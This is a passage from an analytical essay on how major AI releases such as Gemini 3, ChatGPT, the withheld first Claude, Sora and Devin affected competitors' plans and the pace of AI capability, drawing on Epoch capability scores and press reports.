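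However, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said at a conference on 9 December that a big part of the code red effort was to increase the rate of improvement in "focus areas within the models" (Fortune, 2025). Improvements there could count as greater capability. Either way, the disruption was short. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Altman expected the code red to end by January, and a month of redirected work is unlikely to have changed the timing of later models by much more than a month.

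The ECI is too imprecise to detect an effect of a few weeks, as a comparison of OpenAI's pace before and after the code red shows. OpenAI's standard models improved at 9.6 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, then at 14.7 a year up to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which looks like a speed-up. But its more expensive Pro models improved at 27 points a year between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, then at 18, which looks like a slowdown. Both comparisons rest on a few uncertain scores. At the frontier's usual 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is only 1.6 points, about the margin of error on GPT-5.2's score alone, which has an interval of 151.7 to 155.1.

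### Other causes in the same weeks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, six days after Gemini 3 Pro and a week before Altman's memo. It scores 150.0 on the ECI, 3.1 points below Gemini 3 Pro, so its capability step was negative. But it was a serious competitor in programming, where TechCrunch noted that it still led a popular ranking based on users' votes. When telling colleagues how well Garlic was doing, Chen compared it with both Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5.

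The memo's content fits a response to Google better than one to Anthropic. Gemini was attracting consumers with image generation and everyday usefulness, while Anthropic mostly sold to businesses. GPT-5.2 itself fits a response to Anthropic at least as well. OpenAI promoted its skill at coding and office work, and said it equalled or beat human professionals on 70.9% of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of such work. Opus 4.5 scored 59.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 53.3%, so Anthropic was the closer rival on this measure. But OpenAI had settled most of what GPT-5.2 could do before either competitor's model came out. The two releases could have changed at most the timing of the launch and some finishing work.

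Overlapping releases also create a problem for the formula. Suppose that either Gemini 3 or Opus 4.5 alone would have led Altman to declare a code red on 1 December, and that without either he would have waited until 1 January. Removing just one of them would not have changed the date, so each release has an individual effect of zero, even though together they made the declaration happen a month earlier. When releases fall this close together, it makes more sense to estimate their joint effect than to divide it among them.

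OpenAI also had reasons of its own to work harder on ChatGPT. Users had complained that GPT-5, launched in August, was colder and less helpful with simple tasks. Search Engine Land reports that OpenAI had already declared a "code orange", one level below red, over ChatGPT's quality. In the *Core Memory* interview, Chen said OpenAI had spent the past six months strengthening its pretraining, the area where Google's progress had caused the most concern.

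OpenAI had also heard of Google's progress before Gemini 3's release. In a memo before the code red, Altman warned staff to expect "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds" because of Google. The Decoder says that this memo followed reports that Google had overtaken OpenAI in how it developed models. Goldman dates the memo to the last week of November, after the release, but the newsletter The Rundown AI presents it as an advance warning. Altman also urged staff to concentrate on very ambitious bets, such as automating AI research, even if OpenAI fell behind for a while, which was quite different from the advice in the code red.

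OpenAI could still learn from Gemini 3's release how customers would react to a better rival. Windows Central reports that Altman later said Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT's numbers less than he had feared. Other developers may have learned more. Kahn writes that Google's gains from pretraining surprised some people in the field, who had thought companies had nearly exhausted that method.

Executives have motives to overstate or understate a competitor's influence. An outside threat gives them a convenient reason to cancel popular projects and helps them focus a large staff on one task. Chen told Bloomberg, in *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), that the company had used the "code red" label before, whenever it wanted "this focusing effort on one particular topic". The label alone is therefore weaker evidence of an emergency than the headlines implied. At a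 product launch, executives have the opposite incentive, because admitting that they hurried invites questions about whether they tested the model properly. Gemini 3 probably influenced OpenAI less than Altman's memo suggests but more than Simo's remarks to reporters suggest.

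## GPT-3.5, the withheld Claude and ChatGPT

When a strong model gets a large reaction, as Gemini 3 did, it is hard to tell whether rivals are responding to its capability or to the hype. The events of 2022 help separate the two, because three systems of roughly similar ability were received very differently. In March OpenAI offered developers GPT-3.5 through its API, and competitors did not visibly respond. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude at about the same time but did not release it to the public. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, a GPT-3.5 model with some extra training and a chat interface, and within weeks Google had reportedly declared an emergency.

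This comparison is about as close as the AI industry has come to a natural experiment, in which events happen to vary one factor while leaving others roughly constant. Here, the factor is how outsiders encountered the system. The experiment is rough because ChatGPT came last, after image generators such as Stable Diffusion had already raised interest in AI.

### GPT-3.5 in the API

An older and longer table by Epoch AI covers the models of this period. Its scores can be compared with one another but not with those in the September table.

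| Model | Date | Could outsiders use it? | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | January 2022 | Yes | 104.6 (80.0–111.7) |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | March 2022 | Yes | 118.6 (104.3–122.2) |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | No | 111.0 (89.9–116.4) |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | No | 114.6 (98.9–118.8) |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Yes | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July 2023 | Yes | 119.2 (106.1–125.5) |

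The best public model before GPT-3.5 was InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. GPT-3.5 improved on its capability by 14 points, more than two years of progress at the then-normal rate of 6 points a year.

The true step may have been much smaller. The two intervals overlap, and GPT-3.5's spans 18 points. GPT-3.5 was also a family of models that OpenAI kept updating, so its score may partly reflect versions later than March. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an oral history for MIT Technology Review, describes InstructGPT as a tuned version of GPT-3.5, so a 14-point gap between them would be surprising. But even a third of those 14 points would be about twice the median step for the record-setting releases since o1-mini.

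DeepMind presented Chinchilla, a strong model, 14 days after GPT-3.5's date in the table, and its sister company Google presented another, PaLM, six days later. Despite the timing, these can't have been responses to GPT-3.5, because nobody plans, trains and writes up a model the size of PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, in three weeks. Google and DeepMind had been working on the same problem at the same time, and neither let outsiders use its model.

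Accounts of the AI race start with ChatGPT and don't mention any rival hurrying because of GPT-3.5. Few journalists were watching language models in spring 2022, so some private alarm could have gone unrecorded. But reporters have since written so much about that year that a reaction large enough to move staff or launch dates would probably have come out by now.

The most likely explanation is that well-informed competitors learned very little from GPT-3.5. Google had a model nearly as good, and its researchers already knew that larger models trained on more text did better. GPT-3.5's customers were software developers, and Heaven notes that OpenAI didn't pitch any of its models to the general public before ChatGPT. So GPT-3.5 was an advance, probably a large one, under the capability-based definition, but there is no evidence that it was an advance under the effect-based definition.

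### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

Epoch's table has no score for the first Claude. Claude 2, which came out more than a year after Anthropic trained the first Claude, scores about half a point higher than GPT-3.5. The first Claude was therefore probably no better than GPT-3.5 on general benchmarks, although the interval around Claude 2's score is 19 points wide.

According to NDTV, Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had held the model back because it worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company had started the race, Anthropic felt free to release its own model. Amodei thought that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

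The world gained those months only if Claude would otherwise have reached the public as a chatbot and become popular. That is plausible, since Claude was a chatbot from the start, but Anthropic was then little known, and several earlier chatbots had failed to catch on. If Anthropic had instead offered the model to developers through an API, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, rivals might have reacted as little as they did to GPT-3.5.

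*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, presented the delay as an example for others. The paper is about *costly signals*, which are statements or actions that will make the sender lose something if it doesn't follow through. Any company can say that it puts safety first, but giving up money for safety is better evidence, because a company that didn't care would be less willing to do it.

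The paper distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. "Tying hands" means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, "sunk costs" are incurred at the outset, "installment costs" continue into the future, and "reducible costs" are incurred up front but can be offset by later conduct. The paper classes Anthropic's delay as an installment cost because the company gave up future revenue that it could not expect to recover. It argues that by waiting until another company had released something comparable, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have provoked.

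Withholding Claude could not have served as a signal to reassure competitors in 2022, because Anthropic did not publicly explain its restraint until March 2023, when the race was well under way. After that, the decision could improve the company's reputation. It is also unclear how large a sacrifice Anthropic thought it was making. Nobody at OpenAI foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be, and Anthropic probably had no better idea of what a chatbot was worth.

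The praise caused trouble at OpenAI because Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on its board. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser lists the dispute over the paper among the conflicts that preceded the board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023.

### Did news of Claude hasten ChatGPT?

Anthropic had not released Claude, but OpenAI apparently heard about it anyway. People in the AI safety community had long suspected this, and thought it had hastened ChatGPT. The best evidence so far is a June 2026 Reuters report, also published by Daily Sabah as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter said that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022 and that Altman immediately told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as possible. "We got to ship this in two weeks," one of them recalled. OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching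 a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

A changed launch date is the strongest kind of evidence that a rival responded, and this one would mean that ChatGPT came out about three and a half months early. But officials had only considered a March launch, which is weaker evidence than a scheduled one. The sources are also anonymous and were recalling events from more than three years before.

Two earlier accounts give other reasons for the timing, and neither mentions Anthropic. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a February 2023 Forbes report that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 in favour of tools for particular fields. According to Forbes, the company changed course in November because those tools had failed to catch on internally and because products like Stable Diffusion had sharply increased interest in AI. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology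 officer, told the investment firm a16z that OpenAI originally wanted researchers' feedback on dialogue so that it could make GPT-4 safer and more reliable.

These explanations are compatible. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on the chatbot, told Heaven that testers had been using earlier versions for a few months before the launch. OpenAI therefore had something close to a product, several reasons to try it on the public, and no fixed date, so a rumour about a competitor could easily have decided when it launched. The rumour probably did affect the date, though three and a half months is better treated as an upper estimate.

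If so, whether Claude delayed the rush or hastened it depends on the comparison. If Anthropic could have released a popular chatbot at the end of August 2022, holding Claude back delayed the rush by three months, until the end of November. If OpenAI would have waited for GPT-4 in mid-March 2023 had Anthropic never built Claude, then building it brought the rush forward by three and a half months. Amodei's claim that the world gained time uses the first comparison, while a critic who thinks Anthropic should not have been training such models at all would use the second.

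The withheld Claude did not raise the public frontier. Taken literally, the effect-based definition doesn't cover it either, because it applies only to releases, but it would be odd for a definition based on rivals' reactions to exclude a rumour that caused one. If the definition also covers news of a model, and the Reuters account is right, then the unreleased Claude changed a competitor's plans more than the released GPT-3.5 did. As far as anyone has reported, the rumour contained no technical secrets, and OpenAI reacted to the possibility that someone else might release first.

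### What ChatGPT added

ChatGPT's makers thought of it as a small step. "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance," Liam Fedus, an OpenAI scientist, told Heaven. Schulman said standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and earlier models. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on getting models to do what users want, said the same basic models had been in the API for almost a year. Murati called the technology in the API and in ChatGPT "fundamentally the same", with perhaps a small difference in training.

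Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it". Murati recalled that a week before the launch the staff had worried it wasn't good enough. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and was much more excited about that.

What these people said later matches what they expected at the time, although they had reasons to be modest. Engineers who have used a better model for months find the old one dull, and calling a product a "research preview" protects a company if the product fails. Willison (2023) reproduces a passage from The Atlantic about a betting pool in which employees guessed how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. By autumn 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to 凤凰网's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article on a Chinese news site.

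The extra training used *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare the model's answers to a prompt and say which they prefer, and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. OpenAI had already used this method for InstructGPT. For ChatGPT it added conversations to the training data and adjusted the process slightly. Raters now also rewarded behaviour that suits an assistant, such as asking a follow-up question when a request is unclear or declining requests the model shouldn't fulfil.

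Fedus said the conversational data turned out to have a big positive effect. Schulman said the model was better at working out what people wanted, and users could reach a good answer by going back and forth with it. OpenAI's limited tests before the launch suggested it was somewhat more factual than other models, though it still made things up.

Some of this can fairly be called capability. Someone who can't write a careful prompt, but can say "no, I meant the other one", gets more done with ChatGPT than with a model that answers only once. Benchmarks mostly miss this difference because their questions are complete and well worded. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later chat model from the same family, scores 117.2 in Epoch's table, slightly less than GPT-3.5, so there is no sign that training for conversation raised general ability.

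Much of the rest was easier access. Anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT for free, whereas an API is of little use to people who don't program. The ECI doesn't measure ease of access, so ChatGPT's step on it was about zero, though the step would be modestly positive under a definition that counts skill at conversation.

### Google's response

Quartz (2025) wrote that ChatGPT "accidentally started an arms race", citing Google's code red and its scramble to release Bard, Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, and the rush by Chinese technology companies to build chatbots. All of these followed the launch, but they differ a good deal in how much the launch caused them and in whether they changed anyone's research.

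Google had already developed LaMDA, a language model for conversation, before ChatGPT was released. In 2022 it fired an engineer who had published a chat in which LaMDA falsely claimed to be conscious (Fortune, 2023). Two of its chatbot researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had left in 2021. According to Mogg of Digital Trends, they were discouraged by Google's reluctance to take a chance on their work. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, later said that Google had hesitated because it didn't think the technology was ready to be a product.

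Google therefore knew how to build such a chatbot but was reluctant to release one. A search company risks its reputation when it gives wrong answers, and Fortune observed that the benefits of such tools were less clear for Google than for Microsoft, which sells office software. ChatGPT showed that millions of people would use a chatbot despite its mistakes, which made waiting look more dangerous.

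Shortly after the launch, Google declared a "code red" and asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, according to Search Engine Land. Chief executive Sundar Pichai later denied declaring one, according to Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI*. Whether he used the label matters little, because Google's actions are on record.

On 6 February 2023 Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, in what Fortune (2023) described as a test launch. Some reports had speculated that the announcement would come in May. If they were right, Google moved it forward by three months, but ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* treats it as unknown whether Google hurried or kept to its original timetable. Microsoft had planned to present a new version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology on 7 February, and Google's choice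 of day probably had more to do with Bing than with ChatGPT.

The announcement looks hurried. In Google's promotional material, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that even one wrong fact had become a big issue for Google and Microsoft because people expect search engines to be accurate. ChatGPT made similar mistakes every day without embarrassing OpenAI as much. The Bard announcement is a small but clear example of a race leading a company to cut corners, and it involved a model that Google had developed well before the race began.

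The response most likely to have changed research came in April 2023, when Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Until then the two groups had trained separate large models, such as PaLM at Brain and Chinchilla at DeepMind. The merger combined their staff and computing power to develop one series of models, Gemini.

The scores don't show how much time this saved. Gemini 1.0 Pro, which Epoch dates to February 2024, scores 116.7, only two points above PaLM and below GPT-3.5, though it was a mid-sized model, not Google's best. By May 2024 Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3, in the range of the strongest models then available. Google might have merged the groups eventually without ChatGPT, since running two expensive programmes was wasteful. No dated plan for such a merger has come to light, so the number of months gained is unknown.

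### Microsoft, Anthropic and China

Microsoft's investment is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The company had been OpenAI's partner since 2019, and companies rarely negotiate a $10 billion deal from scratch in under two months. ChatGPT's popularity may well have affected the terms. The new Bing also depended on work done before ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI told Heaven that Bing ran on one of its "next-generation models", customised for search, with improvements from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5. Many people correctly guessed that the model was GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained before it released ChatGPT.

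Another reason to leave the investment out of a count of rivals' responses is that the effect-based definition concerns *other* developers, and Microsoft's money went to OpenAI. The investment may have done more for capability than anything Google did that winter, but it did so by funding the company that was already ahead.

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4. Amodei explained that the race had started and Anthropic could now join it. Competitors rarely state the cause of a release so directly. But the release changed only who could use Claude, since Anthropic had already had a version of the model for about a year. Any effect on Anthropic's research would have come later, through the revenue and investment that a public product attracts.

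In China, both the government and companies reacted. Zeng (2025) argues in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders anxious about falling behind the United States and about threats to ideology and the regime. They responded by regulating generative AI at home while promoting China's own capabilities. Regulation could slow Chinese developers and promotion could speed them up, so even the direction of the net effect is not obvious from the policies.

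Chinese models improved quickly. In Epoch's table, Alibaba's Qwen-14B reached 112.0 in September 2023, and 01.AI's Yi-34B reached 117.5 in November, about the level of GPT-3.5 and a year after ChatGPT. ChatGPT gave Chinese developers a reason to hurry, but they could also study LLaMA, whose weights Meta had shared with researchers in February 2023 and whose largest version scores 109.0. We can't tell from the scores how much each contributed to the improvement.

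### How much earlier did the race start?

If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022, a similar product would probably have appeared soon anyway, though the usual account compares events with a world in which none did. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, Microsoft was putting it into a search engine, and some at OpenAI wanted to launch an assistant alongside it in March. Google would probably have been shocked in February or March 2023 instead, by a model about seven points more capable. On that assumption, ChatGPT alarmed rivals two to four months earlier than GPT-4 would have.

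The estimate could be too low. If the Forbes account is right and OpenAI had shelved its chatbot, it might instead have released specialised tools that the public ignored, as it had ignored GPT-3.5. Bing might also have attracted less interest if ChatGPT hadn't first made people curious. Even then, several companies had what they needed to build a chatbot, and Anthropic was holding back the first Claude until another company released one.

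Under the effect-based definition, ChatGPT was probably an advance, but a smaller one than its fame suggests. It clearly changed products, leading Google to announce Bard and Anthropic to release Claude, both based on models the companies already had. It probably also changed research at Google and in China, but nobody has measured by how much. Whether it brought forward AI capability as a whole depends on that effect on research, because the launch dates of Bard and Claude are almost no evidence of when anyone learned to build something better.

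## Demonstrations and early agents: Sora, Devin, Manus and OpenClaw

Anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT and find its faults, but in a demonstration the company chooses what outsiders see, and rivals have to decide how much of it to believe. Some demonstrations are staged but show something the system can really do, while others make it look more capable than it is. Developers have also drawn large responses with products that add no model capability. These are mostly *agents*, systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or code editor. An agent can run on models that other companies already sell and still show a use for them that few people had tried.

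### The Gemini video

On 6 December 2023 Google announced Gemini, the first series of models from its merged research groups, and published a six-minute video of someone apparently chatting with it. The person draws a duck and plays rock, paper, scissors, and a voice comments immediately on what the camera shows. The next day Google told Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that it had made the video by giving the model still images from the footage and typed prompts, rather than live video and speech. In a note accompanying the video, Google had mentioned only that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers.

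In the video, Gemini seems to recognise the game from the hand gestures alone. Google's own article for developers shows that the company gave the model pictures of all three gestures together and a hint that this was a game. Gemini could interpret images, but the video overstated how quickly and independently it did so.

The video attracted much attention, a lot of it hostile after Olson's column, but no rival is known to have moved a launch or reassigned staff because of it. Competitors already knew about the genuine part, image understanding, which OpenAI had offered in ChatGPT since that autumn. Google also did not release Gemini Ultra, the largest model in the series, to the public until February 2024, so it could not take customers from rivals before then.

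A possible exception is OpenAI's presentation of GPT-4o in May 2024, when staff held a live spoken conversation with a model that could see through a phone's camera. This was close to what Google had simulated in its video. But the presentation came five months after the video and one day before Google's annual developer conference, and the conference is a better explanation for the timing.

### Sora's February clips

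On 15 February 2024, ten weeks after the Gemini video, OpenAI presented Sora, which turns a written description into a video of up to a minute. Competitors took this demonstration far more seriously than the Gemini video. Most of the leading tools at the time could generate no more than four seconds of video, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Startup Unveils AI Video Software to Rival OpenAI’s Sora* (2024).

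OpenAI stated on Sora's launch page that every clip came directly from the model without modification. It admitted that the model had weaknesses, such as showing a person biting a cookie without leaving a bite mark. The company limited access to some artists and filmmakers and to red teamers, who look for ways a system could cause harm.

Unmodified clips can still be unrepresentative, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and did not say how many attempts each took. When Meta's researchers compared their own video model with Sora in *Movie Gen* (2024), they had only OpenAI's published clips, so they generated five videos for each prompt and selected from those, which they called "a modest amount of cherry picking". This was a sensible correction, but the number five was a guess at how selective OpenAI had been.

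*The Dawn of Video Generation* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and a university, tested 13 video generation systems with more than 700 prompts. It left out Sora, the standard by which people judged these systems, because outsiders still couldn't use it in October 2024.

### The editing behind "Air Head"

In March OpenAI published a showcase of films that artists had made with Sora. The best known was "Air Head", by the Toronto production company Shy Kids, about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. Patrick Cederberg, who handled its post-production, described the work in an interview for *Actually using SORA* (2024), an article on the visual-effects site fxguide.

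Sora had generated all the footage, but it couldn't keep the character the same from one shot to the next. The balloon changed colour or grew a face, so the team recoloured it and removed the faces by hand. Many clips came out in slow motion for no apparent reason, and the team sped them up. They generated everything at low resolution and enlarged it with other software. When Sora didn't tilt the camera from the character's jeans up to the balloon, they made a tall image and moved the crop upwards. Cederberg guessed that a request for a camera pan worked six times out of ten.

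Cederberg also estimated that they generated about 300 times as much footage as they used, but warned that "my math is bad". For a minute and a half of film, that would be seven and a half hours, or 1,350 clips of 20 seconds each. Cederberg spoke of "hundreds" of clips, most of them 10 to 20 seconds long, so the true ratio was probably lower. Even at 100 to 1, someone who saw only the finished film would have badly overestimated the model's reliability.

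Futurism criticised OpenAI for presenting "Air Head" without a disclaimer that it had needed extra editing. OpenAI's showcase page, *Sora* (2024), now includes a note that the artists edited the videos and were free to modify what Sora produced. The film was still impressive because three people had made it in about two weeks. It was fair evidence of what a small team could do with Sora, but misleading about what Sora could do alone.

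### What competitors could learn from Sora

On the same day, OpenAI published a technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), which gave competitors an outline of the method as well as the clips. Sora is a *diffusion model*, which learns to turn random noise into a clean picture or video by removing the noise in steps. One network compresses the video, and the system cuts the result into small blocks called patches, each covering a small part of the picture for a short time. A *transformer*, the kind of network behind GPT models, then learns to predict what each noisy patch should look like when clean.

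The report also included samples from different stages of training, in which quality improved markedly as OpenAI used more computing power. These samples were useful to a competitor deciding whether a large training run would be worth the money. OpenAI withheld the model and implementation details, so a competitor would still have had to work out how large to make the network and how to prepare the data.

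Sora's general design was already public. OpenAI's references include a 2022 paper that introduced diffusion transformers and a December 2023 Google paper that applied a similar idea to video. Competitors learned from Sora that the approach kept working at a scale few had tried. They also learned how interested people were, as posts with the hashtag "Sora" received over 100 million views on the Chinese platform Weibo within a week.

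### The rival video models

The open-source copies appeared first. In March 2024 two separate groups published Open-Sora and Open-Sora-Plan, both initially built on the code of Latte, an existing research model. Their names suggest that Sora prompted them, and *Open-Sora* (2024) claims to have succeeded in "reproducing key techniques from the Sora report". This is unusually direct evidence that a demonstration caused a response. But when Zeng and colleagues compared open and commercial models that autumn, the commercial ones were clearly ahead in both picture quality and motion, and Open-Sora was not the best of the open ones.

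Commercial competitors began to follow in April. Shengshu, a Beijing startup, presented Vidu on 27 April, and Google presented Veo in May. In June the short-video company Kuaishou introduced Kling, and two American companies, Luma and Runway, released Dream Machine and Gen-3 Alpha. By early October, eight companies, five of them Chinese, had publicly released video products that used these newer models, while OpenAI had not yet done so.

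Announced clip lengths tended to shrink once a product reached users:

| Model | First shown | Longest clip announced | Opened to users | Length of a single clip for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora (OpenAI) | February 2024 | 1 minute | December 2024 | Up to 20 seconds |
| Vidu (Shengshu) | April 2024 | 16 seconds | July 2024 | 4 or 8 seconds |
| Kling (Kuaishou) | June 2024 | 2 minutes | June 2024, by invitation at first | 5 or 10 seconds |

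Kuaishou's figure had some basis, since Kling users could extend a clip to as much as three minutes. Longer clips also cost more to generate, so a company has reason to limit them even if the model works. But ranking the three by their announcements would have given a poor idea of what customers would get.

Vidu is the clearest case of a project that existed before Sora and may have sped up afterwards. Shengshu dated Vidu's main architecture to a paper from September 2022. Shengshu's chief scientist, Zhu Jun, said at the presentation that after Sora's release the team found the two technical plans "highly aligned" and became "even more determined" to continue. Sixth Tone reported that Vidu could make only 4-second clips in February. A fourfold increase in clip length in about ten weeks looks like a response to Sora, but Shengshu might have been about to make longer clips anyway, and the 4-second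 figure is second-hand.

The company certainly wanted its model compared with Sora. Its live demonstration included a car on a mountain road, almost the same scene as one in OpenAI's launch. Bao, Xiang and colleagues later rated the model "on par with Sora" in *Vidu* (2024). They could not have tested Sora properly, and an analyst quoted by Sixth Tone thought Sora was still far ahead in length, variety and richness.

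Kling is harder to judge. It appeared 16 weeks after Sora, and Caixin's *Kuaishou Unveils a Rival to Sora That Produces Video From Text* (2024) placed it in a race among Chinese companies to match OpenAI. TechNode's *Kuaishou unveils Sora-like model, claims it can generate two-minute videos* (2024) reported that Kuaishou described the technology as similar to Sora's. A year later, Wan Pengfei, who led the team behind Kling, told Guan (2025), in *Exclusive Interview with Kuaishou’s Koling*, that Kuaishou had followed video generation for a long time and that Kling emerged with a new round of technical breakthroughs. Sora may have been one of these, but Wan didn't say when the project began. Kuaishou already stored and processed enormous numbers of short videos, so it could plausibly have trained such a model in four months, or have started long before Sora appeared.

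Sora probably affected Google and Runway less. Google's *New generative media models and tools, built with and for creators* listed seven earlier models that had led to Veo. Two months before anyone outside OpenAI saw Sora, *Introducing General World Models* (Germanidis, 2023) announced Runway's long-term project on *world models*, which build an internal picture of an environment and use it to predict what happens next. This shows that Runway didn't need OpenAI to suggest the direction, though it doesn't prove that Gen-3 was already under way. Both companies may have hurried their launches because of Sora, but neither had published an earlier schedule to compare with the actual dates.

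The open-source copies were the response that Sora most clearly caused, but they were also the weakest technically. The strongest competitors were already working on video before Sora. It probably made several of them more willing to spend money on video, and may have led to some models being released weeks or a few months earlier. The ECI doesn't measure video generation, so it doesn't reflect any of this. If companies moved processors and researchers from language models to video, Sora may have slightly delayed progress in general capability.

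### Sora's release and closure

OpenAI opened Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December 2024, nearly ten months after the demonstration. *Sora is here* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the product as a new, faster version called Sora Turbo, so the public never got to test the model behind the February clips. OpenAI warned that Sora Turbo often produced unrealistic physics and struggled with complex actions over long durations. Willison (2024) asked it that day for a pelican riding a bicycle, and the pelican changed direction halfway through. Willison didn't mind much, because users could edit and remix the clips instead of relying on a single attempt.

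By then Sora had capable competitors. A week later Google announced Veo 2, which could produce videos at up to 4K resolution, according to Meyer's *Google DeepMind’s new Veo 2 AI video generator trounces OpenAI’s Sora* (2024). Google can't have built it within the week, though Sora's release may have influenced when Google announced it. Google, rather than OpenAI, was now the company limiting access. Axios' *OpenAI, Google and Runway race to generate AI video* (2025) quoted a video maker who praised how Veo 2 handled a pair of hands slicing a steak, but noted that Google had a waiting list while people could already use rival tools.

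OpenAI launched a separate Sora app in autumn 2025 and announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora entirely. Sora used a lot of computing power, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) linked the decision to a shortage of it and to competition from Anthropic and Google. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the API's closure for 24 September, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI's partnership with Disney also ended. Disney had agreed to license characters and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI.

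When OpenAI announced that it was shutting down the Sora app, it told Engadget that the Sora team would continue its research on simulating the world, now to help robots with physical tasks (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*). OpenAI had from the beginning called Sora a foundation for models that understand the real world, and that research may matter more than the videos.

### Devin

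On 12 March 2024, a month after Sora, a small startup called Cognition introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer". The company's videos showed Devin planning a programming job, writing code, running it and fixing the errors. People could join a waiting list, but few got access at first.

Unlike OpenAI with Sora, Cognition published a benchmark score for Devin. The benchmark, SWE-bench, consists of real problems reported to open-source software projects, and a system solves a problem if its code changes pass tests it hasn't seen. Devin solved 79 of the 570 problems Cognition tested it on, or 13.86%. The best earlier results were 1.96% without help and 4.80% when researchers told the model which files to edit.

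Much of this sevenfold increase came from a change in working method. The older result came from asking a language model for a solution in one go, while Devin could run its code, read the error messages and try again. Cognition didn't announce a new frontier model, so the score is better evidence that people could get more out of existing models than that the models themselves had improved.

Three weeks later, the Princeton group behind SWE-bench released SWE-agent, a free program that let GPT-4 work in a similar way. It solved about 12% of the full benchmark. Devin was tested on only 570 problems, so its score has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points either way, and the two results were barely distinguishable. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-4 for a year, so SWE-agent's result was good evidence that Devin did not depend on a secret model.

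SWE-agent probably wasn't a response to Devin, since three weeks is very little time to design such a system, run it on more than 2,000 problems and write up the results. Devin may have affected when the group published. By contrast, volunteers started OpenDevin, an open-source project to reproduce Devin, within days of Cognition's announcement. They later renamed it OpenHands, and it became a serious research tool.

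Larger companies had begun work on similar tools before Devin appeared. In November 2023 the best-resourced competitor, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, showed Copilot Workspace, which could turn a description of a problem into a plan and then into code. GitHub opened a preview of it at the end of April 2024, which looked like an answer to Devin. Devin may have made such tools more urgent, but GitHub did not get the idea from it.

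### Checking Devin's work

One of Cognition's videos showed Devin taking a paid job from Upwork, a website for freelancers. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, reviewed the video in April 2024 and compared Devin's work with the customer's request. The customer wanted instructions for running an existing image-recognition model on a rented computer, but Devin ran the model itself and produced a report. Brown also found that some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself. He got the original software running in about half an hour.

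Brown's criticism of the video was fair, but it didn't apply to the benchmark result. Cognition had shown that Devin could solve a minority of well-defined problems, then presented a hand-picked job in a way that suggested Devin could do paid freelance work.

Cognition put Devin on general sale in December 2024, for $500 a month, which allowed a better test of its ordinary usefulness. Three researchers at Answer.AI, a small AI lab, used it for a month and reported on 20 tasks in January 2025. Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. The researchers were more troubled by being unable to predict which tasks would work than by the failure rate. Devin sometimes spent days on impossible approaches. Twenty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose them from their own work, but a 15% success rate is far below what most people expect of a software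 engineer.

Devin was nevertheless an early version of something that soon worked. Cognition cut the entry price to $20 in April 2025 and bought Windsurf, the maker of a popular AI code editor, that July. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had their own coding agents. Models had become much better at programming and the demand was obvious, so Devin shouldn't get the credit for these agents. But in March 2024, when models could only just support such a product, Devin showed competitors vividly what it would look like.

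### Manus

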